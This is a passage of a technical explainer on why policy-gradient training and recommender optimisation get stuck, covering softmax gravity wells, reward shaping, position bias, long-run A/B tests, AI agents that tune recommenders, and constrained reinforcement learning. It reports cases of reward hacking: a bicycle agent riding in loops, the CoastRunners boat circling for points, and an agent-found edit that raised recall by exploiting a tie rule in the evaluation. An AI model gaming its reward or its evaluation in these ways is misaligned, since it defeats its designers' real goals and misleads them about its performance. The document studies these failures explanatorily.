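above the best fixed rule in the allowed class, where $g_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost or gain in one step. The gap shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. In the two-state example the bound is $80 \times 0.8^k$. Always going left is only 4.2 worse than always going right, so the bound doesn't rule it out until $k = 14$, although three steps were enough in the simulation. The comparison is also only with fixed rules. A policy that lacks information about its state can sometimes do better by acting randomly, because it then avoids repeating the same mistake forever.

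The method requires a lot of computation. A system that can distinguish ten situations and has three actions in each has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ fixed rules. Estimating the value of a rule means following it for $k$ steps, repeatedly if chance affects the outcome. As $k$ grows, the method comes close to evaluating every rule in full, which gradient methods are meant to avoid.

DeWeese and Qu tested the method only on small artificial problems. In one, two agents each hold the number 0 or 1 and know only their own. They earn 3 per step when both choose 0 and 10 when both choose 1, but each loses 5 when it switches. The ordinary gradient can leave them both choosing 0, for a total of 24.2 instead of the possible 95.8. They escape this policy at $k = 3$. In another problem with two agents, escape takes seven steps. The right $k$ depends on how long a better policy takes to produce a higher total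 reward, which designers may not know in advance.

### States the policy never visits

A policy with full information about its state can still get stuck if training doesn't visit the right states. In DeWeese and Qu's "moat" example, an agent starts on square 4 in a row of seven. Square 1 gives a reward of 1 per step and square 7 gives 20, but squares 5 and 6 give −3 each. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted reward is about 7.3 for always going left and about 140.7 for always going right.

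Suppose the agent currently always goes left. If it steps right once and then turns back, it earns only 3.2, so the gradient discourages the step. The policy needs to change on squares 5 to 7, but the agent never visits them, so $d(s)$ in the gradient formula is zero there.

If some training runs began on square 6, the agent would quickly discover that one more step right leads to the large reward. Going right would then look worthwhile from square 5, and then from square 4. This is why the guarantee requires starting states that cover the problem. Mei and colleagues construct a problem that doesn't meet this condition, in which one state never appears in training, so the gradient for that state is exactly zero and the policy never learns how to act in it.

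Varying the starting state is easy in a simulator, where a program can place the agent on any square, but a live recommender can't make a new user someone who has already spent a month enjoying gardening posts. Longer deviations can also get the agent across the moat. With the k-step gradient, it escapes at $k = 6$.

### Good actions the policy rarely tries

Softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so when the conditions of the guarantee hold, the algorithm always moves away from a poor policy eventually, but this can take a very long time. Mei and colleagues demonstrate this by comparing two starting policies in a problem with a single state and three actions, which give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1.

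| Starting probabilities | Initial push on the best action | Initial push on the second-best action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 1%, 94% | 0.042 | 0.007 | Close to the best policy after 100 steps |
| 1%, 5%, 94% | 0.009 | 0.038 | Over 7,000 steps to leave the second-best action |

In the gradient formula, the push on an action is its probability times its advantage. From the second starting point, both good actions beat the current average reward of about 0.15, but the policy tries the second-best action five times as often, so that action gets more than four times the push. The policy soon chooses it almost every time, and the average reward rises towards 0.9. The best action then has an advantage of only about 0.1 and a tiny probability, so it gets almost no push. Someone watching the reward climb and level off might reasonably conclude that training had finished.

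Mei, Xiao and colleagues call these regions "gravity wells" in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*. They prove that, from some starting policies, the time needed to escape is at least proportional to one over the best action's starting probability. If that action starts out ten times less likely, escape can therefore take ten times as long. Simple tricks such as larger steps didn't work well in their tests.

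"Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax" proposes replacing softmax with an "escort" function, which makes probabilities proportional to $|\theta|^p$ instead of $e^\theta$. The factor $\pi$ in the gradient, which is the action's probability, becomes $\pi^{1-1/p}$. With $p = 2$, an action with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets a factor of 1 in 100. Smaller values of $p$ further weaken the pull toward poor policies, but the guaranteed speed of convergence then gets worse as the number of actions grows.

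When there are many states, the delays can compound. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, build a chain of states with at most three actions each. Training starts with equal probabilities for all actions, every state is equally likely as a starting point, and the gradients are exact. Poor exploration and noise therefore can't explain the delay. Even so, the number of steps needed to get reasonably close to the best policy is at least

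$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}},$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, $\eta$ is the step size, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants.

Learning time explodes because the best action in one state depends on what the policy has learned to do in others. Each main state in the chain takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time taken by the main state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if one main state takes 1,000 steps, those two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

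This problem shows that a guarantee of eventual success can be useless in practice, but Li and colleagues designed it to be hard, so it doesn't show how long training usually takes. They contrast the plain method with *natural policy gradient*, the basis of the widely used algorithms PPO and TRPO. With exact gradients, the number of steps natural policy gradient needs doesn't depend on the number of states. In the one-state case, it removes the factor $\pi$ from the update, so the update for a good action doesn't shrink when the policy rarely takes it. But real systems must estimate advantages from actions they have tried, so their estimates for rare actions are still poor.

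Another common remedy is *entropy regularisation*, which adds a bonus for choosing actions more randomly. Mei and colleagues prove that this makes the shortfall shrink exponentially, but the shortfall is now measured against the policy that scores best with the bonus included. With a bonus weight of 0.1, that policy takes the best of their three actions only 73% of the time. Designers can use a smaller weight or turn the bonus off later, but Mei and colleagues say that handling this bias still needs much more work.

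### Bonuses that invite loops

Search is especially difficult when the reward comes only at the end, as when a boat earns nothing until it finishes a race. The usual solution is *reward shaping*, which adds smaller rewards along the way. But this can replace the search problem with reward misspecification. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for making progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the progress reward over and over.

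In the two-state example, a bonus can first help and then do harm. Suppose designers give the system a bonus each time it switches from left to right. The table shows where a gradient search ends up if it starts from the policy "always left", only for runs that begin in the left state.

| Bonus per switch to the right | Where the search ends | True cost, without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always left | 5.00 |
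| 2 | Always right | 2.00 |
| 10 | Right 73% of the time | 5.16 |

A bonus of 2 removes the local optimum and leaves the best policy unchanged. With a bonus of 10, the system keeps returning to the left to earn the bonus again, and its true cost ends up higher than if it had never moved. A safe bonus is easy to calculate in this example, but in a large system the designers would have to choose one without knowing the best policy.

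OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. According to the post's text in the AI Incident Database, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by completing the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, but the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. A feed-ranking system can similarly collect clicks again and again by showing nearly identical posts.

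### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that doesn't change which policy is best. Designers give each state $s$ a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number that might express how promising the state is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. If $\gamma = 1$, the bonus is the change in potential, so riding 10 metres closer earns 10 and riding 10 metres away loses 10. Around a loop through three states, the total is

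$$[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] + [\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_3)] = 0.$$

In a loop of any length, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the potentials cancel and the bicycle agent would gain nothing by riding in circles.

When $\gamma$ is below 1, the same cancellation works over a whole run. As long as the potentials are bounded, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

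The total depends only on the starting state $s_0$, which the policy doesn't control. The bonus therefore changes every policy's value by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the original and shaped rewards are equivalent, which rules out hacking because no change of policy can raise the expected return under one while lowering it under the other.

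Individual bonuses can still look odd. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a bicycle that stands still 10 metres from the goal receives a bonus of $-9 + 10 = 1$ at every step. After discounting, these bonuses add up to 10, the same total as for riding to the goal, but only riding there also earns the real reward.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy earn the most reward unless the designers know more about the problem. The bonus of 2 was safe in the two-state example only because of the particular costs there.

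A potential-based bonus also preserves any fault in the reward it is added to. DeepMind (2020) describes the points in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it wasn't potential-based. This explanation applies only if the points were added to a correct reward for finishing the race. If the points are the whole reward, as in OpenAI's account, adding a potential-based bonus would leave the boat circling.

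The same property limits what these bonuses can do for a stuck search. Suppose the right state has a potential of 2.5 and the left state has a potential of 0. Switching right now costs nothing, because the bonus of 2 cancels the cost. Switching back costs 4.5, because the system loses the potential it gained. Going right once and then always left costs

$$0 + 0.8 \times 4.5 + 0.64 \times 5 = 6.8,$$

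exactly as before. Since the bonus adds the same constant to every policy's value, it can't change an exact gradient or remove a local optimum.

Potential-based shaping can help a learner that doesn't have exact gradients. In the shaped problem, a learner that considered only the next cost would correctly go right from both states, because that cost includes information the learner would otherwise need several steps to find out. For Q-learning, adding the bonus is equivalent to starting with better estimates of future reward. But choosing a good potential requires a fair idea of which states are valuable. A bonus can remove a local optimum from the exact objective only by changing some policies' values more than others, which can also change which policy is best.

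## How rankings and product tests get stuck

A gradient method stops when no slight change in its probabilities raises the reward. Recommender systems can stall in a similar way without using gradients, because people and software tend to improve them in small steps. For example, software fills a slate one item at a time, a ranking model learns from clicks on the items it already shows, and a product team tries one change and keeps it if a short test goes well.

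### Filling a slate one item at a time

Suppose a front page has room for two articles and should please as many of its six readers as possible. Article X pleases readers 2 to 5, Y pleases readers 1 to 3, and Z pleases readers 4 to 6. A *greedy* algorithm always adds the article that pleases the most additional readers. It picks X, which pleases four readers, and then Y or Z, which adds only one more. Y and Z together would have pleased all six.

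Whether the greedy page is a local optimum depends on which changes count as small. A greedy algorithm only adds articles, so after choosing X it can't do better than five. A search that can also swap one article would replace X with whichever of Y and Z was missing and reach six.

Sorting articles by their individual scores can be worse than greedy selection. If the site had a near-copy of X that pleased the same four readers, sorting would put both X and its copy on the page and please only those four. The greedy algorithm would skip the copy because it wouldn't please any additional readers.

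Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection always gets at least 63% of the best possible value under certain conditions. Write $f(S)$ for the value of a slate $S$, with an empty slate worth zero. Adding an item must never lower the value, and the only limit must be the number of items, $k$. Returns must also diminish, so that an item $x$ adds at least as much to a slate $S$ as to any larger slate $T$ that contains everything in $S$:

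$$f(S \cup \{x\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{x\}) - f(T).$$

The proof is short. Let $f^*$ be the value of the best slate. At any point, adding all $k$ items of the best slate to the greedy one would bring its value to at least $f^*$. Because returns diminish, at least one of those items would close $1/k$ of the gap by itself, and the greedy algorithm picks something at least as good. Each step therefore leaves at most $1 - 1/k$ of the gap, and after $k$ steps

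$$f(\text{greedy}) \;\ge\; \left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k\right] f^* \;>\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) f^*.$$

This guarantees 75% of the best value with two slots and 65% with ten. The front page got five of six readers, or 83%.

The guarantee fails when items are worth more together than separately. Suppose the two halves of a tutorial are worth nothing separately and 10 as a pair, while two unrelated jokes are worth 1 each. The greedy algorithm picks the jokes, for a total of 2, and swapping one joke for half of the tutorial lowers the total to 1. The gardening articles in the earlier example of feeds A, B and C are also worth more together. And if $f$ measures engagement, the theorem guarantees 63% of the best possible engagement, but a slate that achieves this could still be terrible for readers.

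Planning over many visits makes slates harder still. Q-learning needs an estimated value for every action, and there are about $10^{30}$ ways to fill ten ordered slots from 1,000 candidates. SlateQ, a method that Google researchers published in 2019, avoids this by assuming that the user picks at most one item and that only the picked item affects the reward and what the user does later. The long-term value of a slate $A$ in state $s$ is then

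$$Q(s, A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s, A)\; Q(s, i),$$

where $P(i \mid s, A)$ is the chance that the user picks item $i$ from that slate. The system has to learn only one long-term value per item, plus a model of how users choose.

The choice model matters because a user's chance of picking an item depends on what else is in the slate. Suppose two good articles have long-term values of 6 and 5, and a clickbait post has a value of 1. Users are equally likely to pick either article or nothing, but eight times as likely to pick the clickbait. A slate with the better article and the clickbait is worth $0.1 \times 6 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.4$, while a slate with the two articles is worth about 3.7. For some common choice models, software can find the best slate exactly. But SlateQ's assumption rules out the benefit of the gardening articles, since users came to see that feed as a place for discovery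 partly because of posts they didn't open.

### Clicks depend on position

A ranker's training data is biased because people click more on whatever is near the top. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) measured this with 585 American Reddit users. Participants looked at screenshots of r/popular, Reddit's feed of trending posts. Each showed ten posts, and the researchers rotated the order so that different people saw the same post at different ranks. Participants had two minutes to choose one to three posts they would like to read more about. They then rated six of the ten for relevance, quality and whether they seemed misleading.

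Participants selected posts in first place 628 times and posts in ninth place 386 times. The odds of selecting a post were about 40% lower at ranks six to ten than at rank one. Rank had no significant effect on any of the ratings, and only 4.6% of participants said that position had influenced their choices. Showing the number of upvotes and comments made no detectable difference.

A post's position may matter more in a real feed than it did in the experiment. All ten posts in the experiment were already popular, and participants had to choose at least one. On a phone, the tenth post may be several screens down, where many people never see it. The ratings might also have shifted by an amount too small for the study to detect.

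A ranker that ignores this bias can keep a worse article on top indefinitely. Suppose 10% of the readers who notice article A click on it, compared with 12% for article B. Every reader notices the article in first place, but only 60% notice the one in ninth. If A is first and B is ninth, 10% of all readers click on A and only 7.2% click on B, so the ranker leaves A on top.

| Order | Clicks on A per 100 visits | Clicks on B per 100 visits | Total |
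|---|---|---|---|
| A first, B ninth | 10 | 7.2 | 17.2 |
| B first, A ninth | 6 | 12 | 18 |

If A starts in first place, the ranker records more clicks on A and leaves it there. Each day of data makes the ranker more confident. Swapping the two articles would raise total clicks, so this order isn't a local optimum for actual clicks. It looks best only because the ranker's estimates are wrong, and neither a better proxy nor a more powerful search using the same estimates would fix that.

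If the designers know that 60% of people notice ninth place, they can divide B's 7.2 clicks by 0.6 and recover the correct rate of 12%. To learn the 60% figure, they usually have to randomize the order for some visits. Chan and colleagues suggest shuffling the top posts, which would also spread attention more evenly, although they acknowledge that platforms may want feeds to be predictable. No correction works for an article that the system has never shown, because it has no clicks to divide.

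A lead gained by early luck can therefore last. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which Salganik and colleagues ran parallel versions of an online music market. When listeners saw download counts and live rankings, attention became more unequal between songs, and a song's quality only partly explained how many people listened to it.

### Paying to find out

Exploration can break this loop, but it means showing people things they probably won't like as much. Google researchers have tested whether this tradeoff is worthwhile with two kinds of exploration, one meant to find new interests in a user and the other to find an audience for new videos.

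*Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports live tests of three changes to a recommender on a platform with billions of users. The recommender, trained with a policy gradient, picked hundreds of candidates from 10 million items, and another system then ranked those candidates. The main metric was meant to capture how much users enjoy the platform.

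| Change | Compared with | Effect on the enjoyment metric |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus for making more random choices | The existing recommender | No significant gain, and slightly worse when the bonus was larger |
| A larger reward when a user enjoys something on a new topic | The existing recommender | A significant gain that grew over six weeks |
| The same reward, plus a marker in the user's history for each enjoyable surprise | The larger reward alone | A further significant gain in two weeks |

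The first change, the entropy bonus from the previous section, made recommendations more varied, but variety alone didn't help. In offline tests, a medium-sized entropy bonus and the larger reward for new topics produced almost exactly the same variety of topics, but they differed in how often the user wanted the unfamiliar items.

The larger reward quadruples the value of an item if the user enjoys it and hasn't interacted with its topic in the past week. Suppose a familiar football clip earns 1 and a user's first cooking video earns 0.3. The multiplier raises the cooking video's reward to 1.2, so showing it yields more than showing the football clip. A cooking video that the user ignores still earns nothing, whereas a fixed bonus for novelty would reward it anyway.

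This change lowered the recommender's offline score for predicting what users would consume from 0.070 to 0.063, so a team that launched only models with better predictions would have rejected it. When Chen and colleagues instead rewarded items from new creators, the live result was neutral, which suggests that users benefited more from new subjects than from new creators.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of better search from the effect of a better objective. The multiplier encourages exploration, but it also changes the recommender's objective and can change which policy is best. A topic counts as new again after a week's absence, so a policy could in principle collect the bonus repeatedly by rotating the same few topics.

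Exploration of new videos is harder to test. Bi, Chi and colleagues (2023) note that ordinary *A/B tests*, which apply a change to one random group of users and compare them with a control group, often show that exploration has a neutral or even negative effect on engagement. This happens because both groups choose from the same catalogue. Suppose exploration reduces the test group's clicks by one per hundred recommendations but uncovers good videos that add three for both groups. The test group is up by two and the control group by three, so the test shows a loss of one, although both groups are better off.

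The solution is to divide the catalogue as well as the users, so that one group's discoveries don't reach the other. *Online Matching* (2023) reports such a test on about 10 million recently uploaded videos. The researchers split the videos into ten slices and gave one slice to 6% of users in each experiment. Overall engagement fell by only 0.05%, while the number of videos that found an audience grew.

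A larger catalogue is useful only if users benefit from it, so Bi and colleagues measure the value of exploration in two steps. They examine how exploration changes the catalogue, then use real-world experiments to connect its growth with users' long-term experience.

### When a short test gets the sign wrong

A product team that runs A/B tests and keeps every winning change can get stuck at a local optimum, and short tests can also lead it to choose the wrong changes.

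Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, three Google researchers, studied how Google Search users learn to ignore ads. Showing more ads brings in more money at first, but if the ads are often useless, people gradually stop looking at them, and the company can end up earning less than before. The table uses invented figures to show how this could happen.

| Ads per page | Ad clicks per 100 searches, first week | Ad clicks per 100 searches, after a year |
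|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.5 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 17.5 |

A team that starts with four ads and runs week-long tests will add a fifth and reject removing one. Both decisions are wrong in the long run because the tests measure clicks over too short a period. Four ads isn't a local optimum of long-run clicks, since removing a single ad increases them. Bolder changes would make the results worse if the team judged them by the same short-term score.

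The team can measure learning directly by showing both groups the same ads after the test ends. If the group that used to see five ads still clicks less, its members have learned to ignore ads.

Meta has described a similar reversal with notifications, where sending fewer reduced visits in the short run but increased them in the long run. Each notification may bring someone back today, but people who get too many may start to ignore them or switch them off.

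Ten notifications a day could also be a true local optimum. Suppose people who get ten a day start paying attention again only if the number falls to about three. Cutting from ten to nine would then lose visits in the first week and still be losing them a year later, so even a very patient team would stay at ten. To do better, the team would have to try a large cut and wait long enough to see the benefit. Long tests with cuts of several sizes would show which problem the team has.

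Long tests are slow, so companies look for early measures that predict later results, but these measures have their own problems. Ad clicks and visits are also only proxies, even when measured over a year.

### AI agents that redesign recommenders

In 2026, companies began to publish results from AI agents that search over recommender designs. These agents use a large language model to propose changes, test them automatically and keep the ones that work. They can try far more designs than a team of engineers can, but they still have to decide when to accept a change that makes results worse at first.

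*RecHarness* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. People list the kinds of changes the system may make to a model, such as adding layers or using a different training loss. A *bandit* algorithm, which gives more trials to options that have done well while still trying uncertain ones, picks the kind of change, and a language model writes the code. When small changes stop helping, the system may try a structural one. It then has up to four rounds to adjust the rest of the model before comparing the result with the old version.

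One run shows why the delay matters. Its score is how often the recommender ranks the right item in the top ten of 100 candidates.

| Change | Score of the new version | Best accepted score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.5325 | 0.5325 |
| Number of layers | 0.5575 | 0.5575 |
| Settings that limit overfitting | 0.5675 | 0.5675 |
| Way of summarising a user's history | 0.5700 | 0.5700 |
| **New training loss** | 0.5162 | 0.5700 |
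| Overfitting setting, adjusted again | 0.6138 | 0.6138 |
| Summary method, adjusted again | 0.6262 | 0.6262 |

A search that judged each change immediately would have discarded the new loss, because it scored well below the existing model. Like DeWeese and Qu's k-step method, RecHarness keeps a deviation long enough for any benefit to appear. The run doesn't show how much the last two adjustments would have improved the score with the old loss, and Ling and colleagues present the run only as an illustration of the mechanism. In another run, one structural change succeeded after adjustment, but a second reached only 0.5650, so the system returned to its earlier model, which had scored 0.5737.

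The comparison across datasets is better evidence. With one type of recommender on four sets of Amazon reviews, the full system averaged 0.6371. The average fell to 0.5988 when the system couldn't make structural jumps, and to 0.5887 when the language model chose the kind of change instead of the bandit.

These are scores on the validation data that guided the search. A search that keeps the best of many trials partly selects for luck on that data. The validation score rose from about 0.505 for the starting model to an average of 0.637 for the final models. On test data that the search never used, the score rose from about 0.504 to an average of 0.556, so only about two fifths of the improvement carried over.

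Kuaishou also tested a RecHarness design in its advertising system for seven days, on 10% of traffic. Revenue rose by 0.5%, exposure by 0.6% and a measure of value to advertisers by 2.1%. Seven days is too short to find out whether people are learning to ignore the ads.

In *Weight Coding* (2026), Hou, Yang and colleagues at Pinterest had an agent directly edit the numbers inside trained models. Their main example is a model that finds images, or "Pins", related to a query. They measured its *recall*, the share of the Pins users engaged with that appeared in the model's top ten. The agent searched for better values for about 2,000 numbers, which raised recall by 14.1 percentage points. A separate edit to the model's output raised it by roughly 9. Combining the two edits raised it by only 10.2 points, because they partly corrected the same fault. But when the agent repeated the search with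 the output edit in place, the gain reached 15.7 points. An agent that accepted only immediate improvements would have kept the first result and missed the better combination.

Pinterest also found many false gains by checking edits on other days. When the agent remeasured edits that had seemed to change recall by more than a point, 23% of those it remeasured had the opposite effect on another day. Gains from the searched edits stayed positive but shrank by an average of 4.5 points on days not used to guide the search.

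One diagnostic edit raised recall from 0.626 to 0.639 by making items harder to tell apart. The evaluation ranked the correct Pin by counting the items that scored strictly higher, so ties counted in its favour. Hou and colleagues added a stricter check that ranks tied items ahead of the correct Pin.

In week-long live tests with about 10 million users per group, the results depended heavily on what the agent was told to improve. The table compares the edit that had the highest overall recall with the most successful of three edits aimed at saves. The agent adjusted the same set of about 2,100 numbers in both searches.

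| Goal of the search | Close-up views | Saves | Long clicks | Share of shopping Pins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All engagement | +6.7% | −0.3% | +97.0% | +147.9% |
| Saves, with limits on clicks and shopping Pins | +7.6% | +10.7% | −24.9% | −37.8% |

The agent did very well on the first goal and more than doubled the share of shopping Pins, but it did not increase saves. Pinterest had to change the goal to get more saves.

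Company staff wrote or co-wrote these papers about their own products, as Google's researchers did with the exploration tests. Outsiders can rerun RecHarness's offline experiments because its code is public, but they can't repeat the live ones. Pinterest's figures also cover only the Pins found by the edited model. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the site's ranker placed those Pins much higher than before, which took engagement away from Pins found by other models. The gain for Pinterest as a whole was therefore probably smaller.

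## What constraints prevent and what they cause

Constraints, such as Pinterest's limits on clicks and shopping Pins, can rule out policies that score well but do something unwanted. They can also make training swing between two policies, or prevent it from reaching a better policy that meets the constraints.

### A reward with a limit on cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a second running total to the ordinary kind. Each action earns a reward and may also incur a cost, such as a complaint or a view of a harmful item. The aim is

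$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward, $C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost and $d$ is the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. A minimum, such as a required number of shares, fits the same form if each share counts as a negative cost.

The usual way to solve the problem is to move the limit into the score, which gives the *Lagrangian*:

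$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,[C(\pi) - d].$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is a price for each unit of cost above the limit. Once $\lambda$ is fixed, this is an ordinary reward, and any standard learning algorithm can try to maximise it. Designers rarely know the right price in advance, so the system adjusts it after each round:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,[C(\pi) - d]\big).$$

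The penalty weight on a constraint rises when the constrained quantity is above its limit and falls when it is below the limit. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes.

Suppose policy A has an average reward of 10 and an average cost of 4, policy B has a reward of 4 and a cost of 0, and the limit on average cost is 1. A alone exceeds the limit, but using A a quarter of the time and B the rest brings the average cost to exactly 1 and the average reward to 5.5, the best possible within the limit.

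The Lagrangian gives A a score of $10 - 3\lambda$ and B a score of $4 + \lambda$. The scores are equal at $\lambda = 1.5$. A scores higher below that value and B scores higher above it, so a search that always returns a single best policy never returns the mix. The table shows such a search with $\eta = 0.1$.

| Round | Multiplier | Score of A | Score of B | Policy used | Cost | Next multiplier |
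|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 5.65 | 5.45 | A | 4 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 5.75 | B | 0 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 5.05 | 5.65 | B | 0 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 5.35 | 5.55 | B | 0 | 1.45 |

The fifth round repeats the first. Over each four-round cycle, the average cost is 1 and the average reward is 5.5, exactly matching the right policy, but no single round uses that policy. A team that stops training after round 1 will launch a policy with four times the permitted cost. If it stops after any of the other three rounds, its policy will earn 1.5 less reward than the right one.

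Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if some policy meets every limit with room to spare, the system's long-run behaviour meets the limits and its average reward falls short of the best by at most $\eta B^2/2$. Here $B$ is the most by which one step's cost can differ from its limit. In the example $B$ is 3, so the shortfall can't exceed 0.45.

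They also show that the final policy needn't be close to the best one. In their example, an agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much as possible at the base. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem, but no fixed set of weights on the three places ensures that a learner finds this policy.

As a remedy, the designers train a policy that takes the current multiplier as an input, and the system keeps updating the multiplier after launch. In the example, the system would deliberately repeat A, B, B, B for as long as it operates. That could be fine for a robot that has to ration its battery, but users of a feed might reasonably object to one bad day in every four.

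### Who bears the cost

A system can meet an average limit without spreading the burden evenly, for example by permanently giving A to a quarter of users and B to everyone else.

| What must stay at or below 1 | An arrangement with the highest reward | Reward | Highest average cost to any user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost over all users | A quarter of users always get A | 5.5 | 4 |
| Each user's average cost | Every user gets A on a quarter of visits | 5.5 | 1 |
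| The cost of every visit | Everyone always gets B | 4 | 0 |

A constrained Markov decision process, as researchers usually write it, limits only the average cost across users, not the cost to each one. If users differ, the system may earn more reward by concentrating the cost on some of them. Suppose A earns 12 from a quarter of users and about 9.3 from the rest, so that its average is still 10. Giving A to only that quarter raises the overall reward from 5.5 to 6. If the cost is exposure to harmful posts, the users who click on them most may well be the ones the limit was meant to protect.

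Setting a limit for each user fixes this, but it requires a separate multiplier for each person, and a platform may have to estimate someone's cost from only a few visits. In *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024) note that expected cost may be a poor guide to safety and describe alternatives. A *chance constraint* limits the probability of an unsafe event. *Conditional value at risk* is the average cost in the worst cases, such as the worst quarter. If each user in the example must keep the same policy, and the worst-off quarter can bear an average cost of at most 1, only one user in sixteen can get A, and the reward drops to about 4.4.

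### What the theory guarantees

For any multiplier, the highest Lagrangian score is an upper bound on the best reward achievable within the limit, because the penalty never lowers the score of a policy that meets the limit. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and that best reward. In the example, the lowest bound is 5.5, at a multiplier of 1.5, and the best mix also earns 5.5, so the gap is zero. If the system had to choose either A or B instead of mixing them, the best reward within the limit would be 4, and the gap would be 1.5.

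Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for unrestricted policies if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy strictly satisfies every limit. Like Karwowski and colleagues, they use visit counts. For any weighted average of two policies' visit counts, some policy produces exactly those counts, and its reward and cost are the same weighted average of the two policies' rewards and costs. In the example, the best reward for a limit $d$ between 0 and 4 is therefore the straight line $4 + 1.5d$. Its slope is the multiplier, so raising the limit from 1 to 2 increases the best reward by 1.5.

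The theorem is surprising because the reward is not a well-behaved function of the policy's parameters. But the theorem guarantees only that the right penalty weight for the constraint exists. For each weight, the system must still find the best policy, and a gradient search can get stuck in a local optimum just as it can without a constraint.

Real policies are also restricted, usually to those a neural network can represent. Paternain and colleagues show that this restriction does little harm if the network can closely match any policy. If it can get within $\varepsilon$ of the policy in every state, its visit counts are wrong by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.001 per state can grow to 0.1, so systems that plan far ahead need much more accurate networks.

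The gap can reopen when designers don't know exactly how the environment responds and want a policy that works in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example where the gap is above zero but closes when the uncertainty is removed. A recommender that plans with a rough model of its users could have such a gap.

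More recent work tries to guarantee that the final policy is good, not just the average over training. Montenegro, Papini and colleagues prove this for their method under two main assumptions. The first is that the Lagrangian has a saddle point, a policy and multiplier where neither can be improved by changing it alone. The second is *gradient domination*, roughly that the gradient is large whenever the policy is far from the best one, whatever the multiplier. Gradient domination excludes many difficult cases, such as the earlier two-state problem, where the gradient is zero at a policy far worse than the best one.

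Their method also pulls the multiplier towards zero with strength $\omega$, which stops the swinging but introduces a bias. The multiplier settles at $(C - d)/\omega$, so it stays above zero only if the cost $C$ exceeds the limit $d$. With $\omega = 0.1$, a search over mixes of A and B settles on using A about 29% of the time, at a cost of 1.15. Designers can reduce the bias by choosing a smaller $\omega$, or allow for it by setting a stricter limit.

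Without gradient domination, guarantees are weaker. Guin and Bhatnagar (2022), in *A Policy Gradient Approach for Finite Horizon Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study tasks that end after a fixed number of steps. They prove only that, for a given multiplier, their policy converges to a point where the approximate gradient is zero, which may be a local optimum. They tested the method on a grid where the rewards and the squares to avoid moved over time. It nearly kept to the cost limit of 25, while two well-known algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, broke it. In one setting CPO earned more reward, but only by greatly exceeding the limit. The test suited the new method, which learns a separate policy for each time step.

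Designers often want the launched policy to be deterministic, so that they can check and reproduce what it does. In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) train a policy with random noise and then switch the noise off. They prove that, for certain kinds of noise, this reaches the best deterministic policy. But that policy can be much worse than the best mix. If A and B are the only options, the best deterministic policy always chooses B and earns 4, while the best mix earns 5.5.

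### When a requirement blocks the way

A constraint can create a local optimum where there was none. Suppose a feed has one adjustable setting $x$, the share of slots that go to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Clicks per visit are $4 + 6x$. Users seldom complain when the feed is mostly one kind of post, but they dislike an even mix, so complaints per thousand visits are $100x(1-x)$. The designers allow at most 16 complaints per thousand visits.

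| Share of slots, $x$ | Clicks per visit | Complaints per thousand visits | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 5.2 | 16 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 5.8 | 21 | No |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 25 | No |
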